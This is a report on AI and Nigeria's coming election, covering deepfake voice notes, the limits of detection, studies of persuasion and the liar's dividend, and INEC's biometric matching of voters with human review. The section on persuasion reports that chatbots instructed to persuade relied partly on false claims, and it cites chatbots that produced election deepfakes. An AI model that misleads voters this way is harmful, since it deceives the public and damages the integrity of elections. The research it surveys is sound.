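WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. Researchers can search public posts on X for a candidate's name and see how many views they have, but they can't do either with WhatsApp chats. Fact-checkers mostly learn of a fake on WhatsApp when a user sends it to them, as happened with the Tinubu voice notes. The 211 likes on TikTok are therefore a very poor measure of how many people heard the voice notes.

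Voice notes are even harder to fact-check because they contain no text to search and no frames for a reverse image search. Somebody has to listen to the whole recording, and the first sender's name is gone by the time it has passed through a dozen groups. Voice notes also reach people who don't read easily and are unlikely to see a written correction.

Platforms' automatic filters and speech recognition are generally weaker in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo than in English because developers have had less material to train them on. Many people type Yoruba and Igbo without the marks that distinguish words, and Nigerian Pidgin has no single accepted spelling, so even a keyword search of public posts misses many relevant ones.

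Dubawa found videos in which Tinubu appears to speak Hausa, a language he barely knows. In one, he appears to recommend drugs. Most Hausa speakers would take this as a joke. A clone of a northern politician or preacher speaking his own language would lack that clue and could do more damage in places with religious tension.

Some newsrooms have begun to close the gap by publishing fact-checks in several languages. TheCable's *Circulating audio of Obasanjo, Donald Duke was doctored to mislead Nigerians* appears next to a different check, available in English, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin, on a video of Dangote launching an investment scheme. That video is described as AI in the Pidgin headline but as doctored in the English one, so translation doesn't always make the finding clearer. It does let people forward a check to relatives in the language of the original rumour.

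### Organised and foreign campaigns

Nigerian officials have claimed several times that disinformation was coordinated. On 28 May the presidency said it had seen a pattern of coordinated deepfakes and false audio aimed at Tinubu, including a video about a religious leader meant to turn Muslims against him, allAfrica reported. INEC called the posts attributed to its chairman part of a "coordinated disinformation campaign". Both may be right, but each claim came from the target of the alleged attack. Evidence of coordination would be accounts that share an operator, a payment or a script, or that post the same material within minutes. Many people who dislike the same president can also produce a run of hostile fakes without coordinating.

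Police say they have raided phone farms, where an operator runs fake accounts on large numbers of handsets (Ncube, 2026, *Nigeria Police Target AI Fakes Before Vote*). This is more concrete evidence, since such a setup has to be deliberate. But phone farms also serve fraudsters and people who sell followers, so linking them to the election would require knowing what the accounts posted or who the clients were.

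Dubawa's best example of domestic political operators dates from July 2025. On the day Obi denied ever meeting Sani Abacha, Nigeria's military ruler in the 1990s, an X account posted a fabricated picture of the two men having tea. Eight days later it had about 134,000 views. The account's profile describes its owner as a "reputation builder and seller", and a second account, which turned the picture into a video, had posted many other AI-made attacks on Obi. The accounts appear to do this as a business, or at least regularly. Obi's supporters blamed Atiku's camp, but Dubawa did not show that anybody had paid for the picture, and a similar one of Tinubu with Abacha was also circulating.

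Evidence of foreign involvement in the 2027 campaign is weaker. Dubawa says that the firms Cambridge Analytica and Team Jorge worked against opposition candidates in 2015, and that Russia pays local influencers in Africa to spread its messages. It also describes fakes of Donald Trump aimed at Nigerians, one of which had 871,000 views on X. But Nigerians could have made these fakes to attract attention, and the 2015 operations show only that outsiders have taken an interest in Nigerian elections before.

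Predictions for 2027 go well beyond these cases. Bloomwit Africa expects the country's first "deepfake election", but it sells reputation advice and addressed its warning to businesses that could become clients. allAfrica's *AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (2026) covers a September lecture in which Dapo Olorunyomi, the publisher of Premium Times, warned of fabricated results. A website with false results did appear in November. There seems to be no documented case of a cloned voice or generated video being used to tell Nigerians that their election had moved or their polling unit had closed. That is only mildly reassuring in early December, because anyone planning such a fake would do best to wait until voters had no time to check it.

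## What studies show about fakes, persuasion and votes

People who warn that AI could undermine an election may mean that voters will believe a fake, vote differently, stay at home or reject the result. Researchers have repeatedly shown that people mistake cloned voices and generated videos for real ones. They have also measured changes in how people intend to vote, but mostly after conversations with chatbots rather than exposure to deepfakes. There is little evidence on turnout and almost none on whether fakes lead people to reject a result.

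### The elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum named misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying them. The same month, by one estimate, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a political consultant hired a magician to make the audio for $150 and was later fined $6 million. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the audio took 20 minutes and cost one dollar to make, but nobody repeated the scheme.

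After the US presidential election, several reviewers concluded that fears about AI had been exaggerated. The most detailed count is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which covers every case in WIRED magazine's collection of AI uses in elections worldwide that year. For each case, the reviewers asked what the AI was for and what similar content would have cost without it. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* therefore argues that the demand for false stories matters more than the supply. On this view, a voter who wants to believe the worst of a candidate will accept an old video with a false caption, so better technology adds little.

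Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 AI-made items that went viral during the European elections, and almost no sign that they had an effect, according to Vice's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. Most people who saw the items already agreed with them. Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the main false stories in the last weeks of the US campaign, about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

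Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* objects that there was too little data to say that AI had not mattered. The objection is fair because reviewers can count only the fakes that somebody noticed, and those on WhatsApp are easy to miss. They also can't tell from a count whether the fakes moved the vote by half a percentage point. The reviews found no election that a deepfake clearly decided, but that doesn't show that deepfakes had no effect.

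The proportions, at least, have held up in a separate database of political deepfakes. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the total, even around elections.

### Whether people can spot a fake

*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 529 people could tell artificial speech from genuine speech in English and Mandarin. They caught the fakes 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The fake voices came from older software than a forger would use today.

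Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs, the commercial service behind the Biden call, to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from two recordings each. They ran two tests with 604 listeners in total. In the first, listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, but only 11% of the time when the clips were of two different people with similar voices.

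In the second test, listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The mistakes about real voices matter as much as the missed clones. If a voter received 100 political voice notes, ten of them fake, and judged them as well as these listeners did, she would catch six of the fakes but also reject about 29 of the 90 genuine notes. About five in six of the notes she distrusted would therefore be real.

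The listeners had never heard these speakers before, and Nigerians might do better with a voice they know. The clips averaged about five seconds, and people did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged videos of political speeches with at least 80% accuracy, though they did worse from the sound alone.

A public campaign probably could not teach people to tell cloned voices from real ones. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but did not make them better at identifying it. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners tended to call the voice human, even with cheap clones made from little data.

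In the most recent experiment on video, researchers at Utah Valley University spent one weekend putting one colleague's face and voice on another's performance, using an old laptop and free or cheap software. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure, showed them a real or fake video arguing for or against it, and asked again. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that the fakes moved opinion about as much as the real videos. Nearly 60% of the people who saw a fake called it real, and 16% recognised it as fake.

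TechBuzz News wrongly reports that last figure as "roughly an 84% chance you would believe it", when about a quarter of those viewers called the video neither real nor fake. That the fakes persuaded as well as the originals is not surprising, because the script was the same and the speakers were strangers, so viewers had no reason to find the fake out of character. A video of Atiku Abubakar praising Bola Tinubu would be harder to believe.

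In 2021, Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and his colleagues tested that kind of fake. They showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine speech or a deepfake of a well-known politician. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters. A fact-check shown straight after the video made people believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation.

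Most of the damage faded within the week, so a fake that appears in early December is much less worrying than one that appears two days before the vote.

### Whether software can spot one

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) found that people and the automatic detectors of the time spotted fake audio about equally well and had similar weaknesses. It also found that native English speakers were better than others at spotting fake English speech, which suggests that a Hausa speaker would be a better judge of a Hausa voice note than a foreign analyst.

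The best detectors have since improved greatly, at least in the laboratory. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) compares detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across ten European languages and Chinese, the best detector always scored at least 0.99, while the worst scored between 0.40 and 0.58. Another scored 0.96 in Croatian but only 0.54 in Chinese, so a tool that works well in one language can be nearly useless in another. A journalist who uploads a clip to a commercial service may not know whether its detector works well in the clip's language.

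There seems to be no published test of audio deepfake detectors on Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Nigerian-accented English. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) describes a similar gap in South-East Asia, where researchers built a public test set for one newer type of artificial speech because existing systems centred on English. *Toward Transdisciplinary Approaches to Audio Deepfake Discernment* (2024) reports that most detectors also ignore accents and other features that a linguist would notice. In that study, adding experts' notes on English pronunciation to the data improved detection. Researchers could do the same for Nigerian speech, but they are unlikely to finish by January.

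Compression is another problem because WhatsApp shrinks audio files before sending them, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors can use. Detectors that score highly on clean recordings may therefore not do as well on a voice note that people have forwarded and re-uploaded several times. The mixed scores Dubawa got for the fake Tinubu voice notes are consistent with this.

The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even if they had made the material themselves. The chatbots were much better at challenging false claims about elections, so a voter would do better to ask one whether the polling date has changed than whether a recording is genuine.

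### Whether calling the truth fake works

The main evidence on the liar's dividend comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments run in 2021 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real politician's embarrassing remarks or watched them on video, then read a reply in which the politician falsely called the story fake. Some replies stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while others blamed political opponents.

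After written reports, the two kinds of false denial raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with no reply. In one experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. After video reports, the denials failed to raise support in three of four tests. A fact-check could cancel the support gained from a denial.

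Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find that a politician can benefit when a real video is falsely called a deepfake. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of an American state politician slurring and supposedly drunk. Participants who then read that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership more than one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology.

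The two papers' results differ partly because they compared lying with different responses. Schiff and colleagues tested whether lying worked better than silence, while the German experiment found that it worked better than apologising. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, which could lower the rating by itself. The belief that somebody had manipulated the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in the German experiment.

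Neither team tested audio on its own, although disputed recordings in Nigeria are often phone calls or voice notes. Audio may fall somewhere between text and video, because listeners hear the politician's voice but can't see who is speaking.

The closest African evidence is from Sudan. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) examined the most-liked comments under two posts on X about audio recordings from the civil war. One post shared a fake in which the army's commander seemed to plan attacks on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust. In the other, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-made. Of 105 comments, 91% rejected his claim and 2% accepted it.

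Those commenters were right both times, but usually not because the audio sounded odd to them. Only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust given under the fake concerned AI. More often, people defended the army or attacked the man who had posted the recording. Some thought it was real and argued that the commander's orders were justified. Ardol's critics did discuss the audio, saying it had inside jokes and overlapping voices that they thought AI could not yet produce. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now.

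The most-liked comments on two X posts are a small and poor sample of Sudanese public opinion. The study still suggests that a politician with a bad reputation may get no benefit from dismissing a recording as a deepfake, while voters who already like him may need little persuading. Mohamed also describes a recording whose creator made it as a warning and openly said it was AI-generated. Others later shared it as real and Sudan's national television broadcast it, so the label on the original post did not help people who heard only a copy.

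### Whether AI changes votes

The largest trials of AI persuasion involve chatbots that argue openly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

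The average chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. When they contacted participants in one of the three experiments again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, some of it false. In the most persuasive combination, nearly 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in the United States. These results make the microtargeting that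 Amupitan fears somewhat less alarming.

In the same British trials, a 200-word message written by AI moved opinions by 6 to 7 points, Hackenburg and colleagues report in the version accepted for publication. Such a message is a better comparison for Nigeria, where people can forward a short text on WhatsApp but few are likely to spend nine minutes debating a campaign's chatbot.

Opinions on issues are easier to move than opinions on famous candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost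 four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters just over two towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points.

The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Compared with a chatbot supporting the rival candidate, a pro-Harris chatbot raised the share choosing Harris by 3.1 percentage points, and a pro-Trump one raised Trump's share by 2.2. The corresponding effects in Canada and Poland were 6 to 10 points.

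Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising is thought to change less than one percentage point of votes. They caution that the chatbot experiments leave out the competing messages of a real campaign and voters' freedom to ignore the chatbot. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants in Lin's experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. That could have made them more guarded, so a hidden campaign might persuade more people. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is partisan, and most Nigerians would assume that a chatbot that kept praising Tinubu was partisan.

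None of these experiments counted actual votes. The American midterms of November 2026 were a real election with a great deal of AI-made advertising, but not a controlled test. Ridout and Franz (2026) gave totals as of early October in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Two weeks later, Walker (2026) gave a higher spending total in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* and reported that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democrats in invented scenes.

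Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. Javaid (2026) reported that *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The results make it hard to believe that such ads are overwhelmingly powerful, but parties lose for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done slightly worse without the ads. The results also may not apply to anonymous voice notes that arrive the night before a vote, since these differ from campaign ads.

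### Staying at home and rejecting the result

Lin and colleagues provide the best evidence on turnout, although they asked only how likely people were to vote. In the United States, a chatbot that supported a participant's own candidate raised that likelihood by about 2.5 points, and one that supported the other candidate did not lower it. In Canada, the chatbots had no overall effect, and in Poland, supporters of only one of the two candidates became more likely to vote.

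These chatbots were meant to win votes, whereas a false polling date can keep even a keen voter from voting. Researchers can hardly test this in a real election, because they would have to give voters the wrong date. The Biden call remains the nearest real example, and there seems to be no estimate of how many people it kept from voting.

Turnout could change more in Nigeria than in the countries where these experiments took place. The typical American participant was already 100% certain to vote. In Nigeria, the three leading candidates of 2023 together received about 22 million votes, while more than 100 million people are now registered. Many Nigerians are evidently undecided about whether to vote, and a fake about violence at polling units might scare some of them away.

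The evidence is weakest on whether fakes make people reject an election result. Schiff's team and Grohmann's team both found that one false denial did not reduce trust in the media, but neither asked about trust in elections. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written warnings could protect people from believing false election claims, with 5,432 American voters before the 2024 election and 4,385 in a second survey after it. They did not test how much harm a fake does.

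*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that other experts share Babatunde's worry that voters will start to doubt what is real. The figures from the voice experiments support that worry. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarmist talk about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. In Nigeria, the failed uploads of 2023 gave people a reason to doubt the result that had nothing to do with AI.

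### How far the sceptics' case holds in Nigeria

The sceptics are right about much of what Nigerian fact-checkers have found so far, because it is old footage with new captions, which costs nothing to make and needs no AI.

Their argument about small effects also fits the last presidential race. To overtake Tinubu in 2023, Atiku would have needed about 900,000 of Tinubu's voters, roughly one in ten, to switch to him. No experiment suggests that a single deepfake could do that nationwide. But Nigerians will also elect 469 members of the National Assembly, as well as governors and state assemblies, and some of those races will be much closer. A fake in one language about one local candidate might get little attention from fact-checkers in Abuja.

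The sceptics' argument is weaker still for last-minute fakes, because the damage has no time to fade before people vote. The reviews of 2024 are somewhat reassuring, since forgers had the same incentive to wait then and no decisive case emerged.

Better AI models improve the realism of fakes more than they improve persuasiveness. The deepfakes in the Hameleers experiment had visible glitches and used human voice actors, whom forgers no longer need. In Utah, people recognised far fewer fakes in 2026 than in a similar study two years earlier. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a chatbot with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Training a model specifically to persuade can add more, and it made even a small, free model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one.

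Trust in institutions is low in Nigeria. Voters who distrust everyone may dismiss a fake, as most of the Sudanese commenters did, but they may also dismiss INEC's correction. Experiments in countries where more people trust official sources can't show which effect would be larger.

Of these findings, the difficulty of recognising a cloned voice probably applies best to Nigeria, because it depends more on hearing than on politics. But clones of Nigerian accents may be less accurate than clones of American ones, which would make them easier to detect. The sizes of the persuasion effects apply less well, because they differed by a factor of three or more between the United States and Poland, and Nigerian voters also weigh religion, region and personal ties to candidates who often change parties.

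There seems to be no published experiment on deepfakes or AI persuasion among Nigerian voters. A university could run a useful one quite cheaply by playing listeners real and cloned voice notes in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Pidgin and English that had first been sent through WhatsApp. It could then ask the listeners which notes were real and whether they would still vote.

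## Machine matching of voters and human review

Participants in Abuja also raised the danger of mistakes in INEC's own software, which the deepfake experiments do not address. ABIS may mistake two people for one when the commission cleans the register, and a BVAS device may fail to recognise a voter on election day. The forum asked that alerts about duplicate registrations lead to human investigation, never automatic deletion. INEC's written procedure already provides for this, but it is less clear how carefully its officials can examine 1.5 million alerts.

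### How ABIS finds a duplicate

ABIS first turns each face and fingerprint into a template, a compact numerical description. A fingerprint template usually records where the ridges end or fork and which way they run. For a face, a neural network trained on many photographs produces a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. The software compares two templates and scores their similarity. If the score is above a threshold set in advance, ABIS flags the pair as a possible duplicate.

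Machine matching can wrongly score two different people above the threshold (a false match) or two records of the same person below it (a false non-match). With a given system, raising the threshold puts fewer innocent voters under suspicion but leaves more duplicates on the register. Better cameras or software can reduce both errors. INEC has apparently not published its threshold or either error rate.

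Even a tiny error rate can produce many false matches when the register is this large. About 12.3 million people completed their registration in the 2021 and 2022 drive, when the register already held about 84 million. Comparing every new record with every old one takes roughly a million billion (10¹⁵) comparisons. With a hypothetical false-match rate of one in a trillion, ABIS would wrongly flag about 1,000 pairs. At one in 10 billion, it would wrongly flag about 100,000, and at one in a million, a rate that would be fine for unlocking a phone, about a billion. That is a good reason to combine the face with fingerprints in a search of this size.

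The example also assumes that errors are spread evenly, but twins, close relatives and people with blurred photographs are more likely to be mistaken for someone else.

Peoples Gazette's *Preliminary register of voters now stands at 93.5 million* (2022) reports that INEC invalidated 2,780,756 of the new registrations, or 22.6%, at the end of that drive. These included under-age applicants and fake entries as well as duplicates, so the figure doesn't show how many people had registered twice. International IDEA gives more than 2.78 million as the number of entries that "needed review". If both accounts are accurate, reviewers invalidated every entry flagged for review. More likely, International IDEA gave the number of entries invalidated as the number flagged.

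### What officials did with the alerts of 2026

INEC has drafted a guide to removing duplicates. According to International IDEA, ABIS only flags a suspected duplicate, and an authorised officer decides whether to remove it. INEC records the time of each decision and the name of the officer, and voters can complain or appeal. These records could help an auditor see, for instance, whether one officer had approved 3,000 removals in an afternoon.

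ABIS searches only INEC's own records, a restriction meant to reduce false matches. In September, Premium Times reported that the commission was also using National Identification Numbers to clean the register. Both can be true if INEC compares the numbers separately from the faces and fingerprints. The numbers could also protect voters from false matches, since two records with different, genuine identity numbers probably belong to two people.

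INEC's latest registration drive ran from 25 August 2025 to 26 July 2026. The commission has published much more about its outcome than it did in 2022. The figures below come from THISDAY's *INEC Removes 1.6m Invalid Registrations From Voters Register* (2026).

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| New registrations INEC collected | 11,088,238 |
| Alerts from ABIS | 1,545,052 |
| Invalid, excluded before INEC displayed the register | 1,277,052 |
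| Cases INEC reviewed after the display | 268,000 |
| – removed | 217,722 |
| – cleared and kept | 50,278 |
| Further invalid records from additional screening | 113,886 |
| Total removed | 1,608,660 |

The Guardian Nigeria had earlier added up the numbers INEC announced for the three phases and got 10,188,755, about 900,000 fewer than the starting figure. Late uploads from registration centres might account for the difference, but INEC does not seem to have explained it.

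The best evidence that human review helps is that officials cleared almost one in five of the 268,000 cases. Automatic deletion would have removed those 50,278 people's new registrations. INEC also appears to have kept the disputed records on the displayed register while it examined them, in line with the forum's request for no automatic "suspension".

The 1,277,052 records that INEC excluded earlier are harder to judge. allAfrica reported that the 268,000 reviews followed public complaints, but the two groups add up exactly to the number of ABIS alerts, so every alert that INEC settled before the display apparently ended in removal. Amupitan said these records had been "confirmed" as invalid, but not who had confirmed them or how. INEC may have removed the near-certain matches quickly and set the doubtful ones aside for closer review. That would be a sensible use of staff, but most removals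 would then have received the lighter check. If 1% of these earlier removals were wrong, nearly 13,000 people would have lost a valid registration.

THISDAY adds to the doubt by reporting that Amupitan said ABIS "voided" the second registrations of people who had moved house. He may have been speaking loosely about officers' decisions. If he meant it literally, the software did what the forum asked INEC to forbid.

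The figures also allow a rough guess at how often ABIS wrongly matches records. Comparing 11 million new records with about 93 million old ones takes roughly 10¹⁵ comparisons. If all 50,278 cleared cases were false matches, the rate would be about five in 100 billion, which is between the two rates in the illustration. The true rate could be higher if INEC wrongly upheld some alerts, or lower if ABIS flagged some cleared records for other reasons.

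### Whether a reviewer will disagree with the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists found that people in flight simulators followed wrong advice from a usually reliable automated aid despite conflicting instrument readings. INEC's reviewers work in similar conditions. By the commission's count, about 97% of ABIS alerts in 2026 were right, so an officer who always agreed with the software would look very accurate. Comparing photographs of strangers is also difficult, and even passport officers make mistakes.

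The officers who cleared almost a fifth of the doubtful cases were evidently willing to disagree with the software. Nobody outside INEC can say how many of the software's mistakes they missed, and there seems to be no published test of the officers' accuracy. INEC could test them by adding pairs of records known to belong to different people to their work and counting how many they wrongly confirm as duplicates. It could also have two officers judge each doubtful pair separately, without seeing the software's score.

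Reviewers also need time. On 9 November INEC decided to clean the older part of the register as well, covering 2011 to 2023. By 1 December this work had identified about 2.4 million invalid names, Amupitan told the parties, according to allAfrica. That is about 109,000 names a day for 22 days. At two minutes per name, INEC would have needed about 450 officers working eight hours a day with no days off. At 30 seconds per name, it would have needed about 110, but they would have had little time to compare the two faces, the fingerprints and the personal details.

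INEC may have done some of the checking earlier, because its decision covered records it had already flagged as well as "obvious cases". Officers can confirm an exact copy of a record in seconds. But the commission does not appear to have said how many officers did the work, so outsiders cannot tell how long they spent on each name.

Amupitan also announced on 1 December that INEC had adopted an AI governance framework it prepared with IFES and the British High Commission, allAfrica reported. The framework could still help with complaints about the final register, due on 15 December, if INEC publishes it and it specifies how officers must handle an alert.

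### Voters who don't know about the alert

Voters can contest a removal only if they find out about it. Suleiman (2026) reported in *INEC publishes preliminary voter register online after missing legal deadline* that INEC displayed the preliminary register in the wards from 9 to 15 October but did not put it online until 26 October. If the 14 days for claims and objections ran from the end of the display, voters who relied on the website had about three days left.

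By 30 October INEC had received more than 4,800 claims and about 600 objections, according to Vanguard. The Tide's *Preliminary Voters Register* (2026) reported that Amupitan gave the same figures to an ECOWAS fact-finding mission. The claims amount to fewer than four for every 1,000 registrations that INEC had excluded before the display. The number may be low because nearly all the removals were correct, or because few people checked the register. Someone who had registered months earlier without trouble had little reason to check.

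Amupitan attributes most of the complaints about missing names to people who had registered before 2023, moved, and then registered again instead of transferring. INEC cancelled the new entry and kept the old one. ABIS was right that these people had two records. But a voter who moved from Kano to Lagos can now vote only in Kano, about a day's drive away. The registration drive had ended in July, so it was presumably too late to transfer.

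INEC could have warned many of these people. Its handbook *Innovations in Electoral Technology* says that the registration tablets record applicants' phone numbers and email addresses, and that voters can check their details on a website called the Voter Verification System. A text message linking to that website, sent before a cancellation became final, would have given people who had moved a chance to choose which record to keep.

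### Records that raise no alert

Human review of alerts cannot catch an invalid record that ABIS never flags. A search for duplicates can easily miss an invented person, because an AI-generated face may resemble nobody on the register. The public noticed suspicious photographs of this kind after the display and online publication, when INEC had finished its first round of screening.

INEC has accused 54 registration officials in ten states, 19 of them permanent employees, of involvement in irregularities. allAfrica reported that some officials abused provisions for exceptional cases, including those for people with disabilities. These provisions are necessary because some applicants have no usable fingerprints. They presumably also make a fake registration easier to enter, since an official who can skip the fingerprints needs only a photograph.

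Additional screening found 113,886 more invalid registrations, so the original alerts were incomplete. ABIS either missed these records or was not checking for what was wrong with them. Earlier clean-ups had also missed the 2.4 million invalid names in the older records. Poor data may be part of the reason. According to INEC's handbook, previous devices captured low-quality photographs and fingerprints. Two bad pictures of the same person are less likely to reach the matching threshold, and lowering it to catch them would flag more innocent voters.

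In February INEC (2026) announced a nationwide exercise to revalidate voters, which would have updated old fingerprints and photographs. It later postponed the exercise until after the elections because people objected that it was too close to the vote. The objection was understandable, as asking tens of millions of people to appear in person would have stopped some from voting. But BVAS will now have to compare voters with the old photographs on 16 January.

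### When the device does not recognise a voter

BVAS has a simpler task than ABIS because it compares a voter with only the record that belongs to her card, so a false match is much less likely. A false non-match is the greater worry. A voter whom BVAS wrongly rejects has only until the polling unit closes to get the mistake corrected, whereas officials may have weeks to correct a wrong flag from ABIS.

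INEC's *Voter Education & Guidelines* says that the device tries a fingerprint first and switches to the face if that fails. It does not say what happens if both fail, but INEC has publicly explained elsewhere that the device then locks the voter out.

In Ekiti State on 20 June 2026, a 90-year-old woman brought her voter's card to her polling unit for the governorship election. The accreditation device could capture neither her fingerprint nor her face, Adisa writes. Officials at other units repeatedly tried and failed to accredit elderly voters, and the Situation Room, a coalition of civic groups, found that problems with facial recognition especially affected older people. Some voters gave up and left, according to Premium Times' *#EkitiDecides2026* (2026).

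INEC had reason to expect this. In November 2024, a presiding officer in Ondo State said the device could not capture the faces of some elderly voters, Peoples Gazette reported. The problem is not confined to the very old. In Osun State, two months after the Ekiti election, 55-year-old Sharafa Lasisi said officials sent him away when facial verification failed, and that it failed again when he came back later.

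#### How 10% and 96% can both be true

Two groups of observers seemed to disagree about how well BVAS worked in Ekiti. Yiaga Africa reported that BVAS had prevented some voters from being accredited in 10% of its 250 sampled polling units. The EU-SDGN Election Observation Hub, a project funded by the European Union, reported 96% BVAS performance across 246 units.

Yiaga Africa counted a unit as affected if the device refused even a few people there because it could not verify their cards or did not recognise their fingerprints or faces. As an invented example, suppose that each of the 25 affected units turned away three voters and that 200 people came to vote at each of the 250 units. The device would have refused 75 of 50,000 people, or about one in 670, but observers could truthfully have reported that it was working at all 250 units.

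Adisa compares the two findings but does not say what the 96% measures. It is consistent with Yiaga Africa's result if it is the share of units where the device worked properly. If it were the share of voters whom the device accepted, it would be alarming, because one voter in 25 would have been refused. Yiaga Africa's figure comes from a random sample of 250 units, so the true share was probably between about 6% and 14%.

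Neither figure shows how many people lost their vote. If the January election resembled Ekiti, about 17,700 of Nigeria's 176,846 polling units would refuse at least one voter, but the number of people refused could be 20,000 or several times that. At the 2023 turnout of 26.7%, about 27 million people would vote, and if BVAS wrongly refused one in 1,000 of them, that would be about 27,000 people. That many refusals would rarely change a presidential result, but they might matter in a close state assembly race, particularly if they were concentrated in places with many elderly voters.

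#### INEC's explanation

Amupitan says that storage temperature is one reason the devices sometimes fail. allAfrica reported that INEC has built temperature-monitored storage facilities in the states and bought 57,000 more devices. These are good measures against machines that break down or respond slowly. They are less likely to help the woman in Ekiti, because a badly stored device should fail for young voters as well. Worn fingerprints and old photographs more plausibly explain a failure that mostly affects the elderly.

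Amupitan also said that in INEC's mock exercise on 28 November, verification took under 25 seconds per voter in most places. At that speed, a device could check its maximum of 850 voters in just under the six hours that polling units are open. If turnout is similar to 2023's, each device would check only about 230 people, so officials should have plenty of time for repeated attempts. But an average speed for accepted voters doesn't show how many voters a device rejects.

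### The argument for individual redress

After Ekiti, observers asked INEC for another way to verify elderly voters whom BVAS does not recognise. Adisa argues more broadly that if the law makes machine recognition a condition of voting, the system must include a remedy for failed recognition. He points out that the Electoral Act requires INEC to record disabilities in the register and help disabled people cast their ballots, but offers no equivalent remedy to people whom the device rejects between registration and voting. Article 29 of the UN disability convention also requires accessible voting procedures.

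INEC argues that a strict rule is needed to prevent fraud. Amupitan says BVAS will prevent multiple voting because every voter must be present and pass the check. Under the more lenient system used with the older card readers, officials could fill in an incident form and let a person vote after a failed fingerprint check, which allowed dishonest officials to bypass the machine. INEC ruled out the form for the 2023 election. The accusations against the 54 officials over the register strengthen the commission's argument, because some of them allegedly abused this kind of exception.

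However, a fraudster needs many false accreditations to change a result, while a genuine voter needs to be accredited only once. So besides having party agents countersign each exception, INEC could cap the number allowed at each polling unit, photograph everyone who uses one and publish the totals. An official trying to invent 200 voters would quickly reach the cap.

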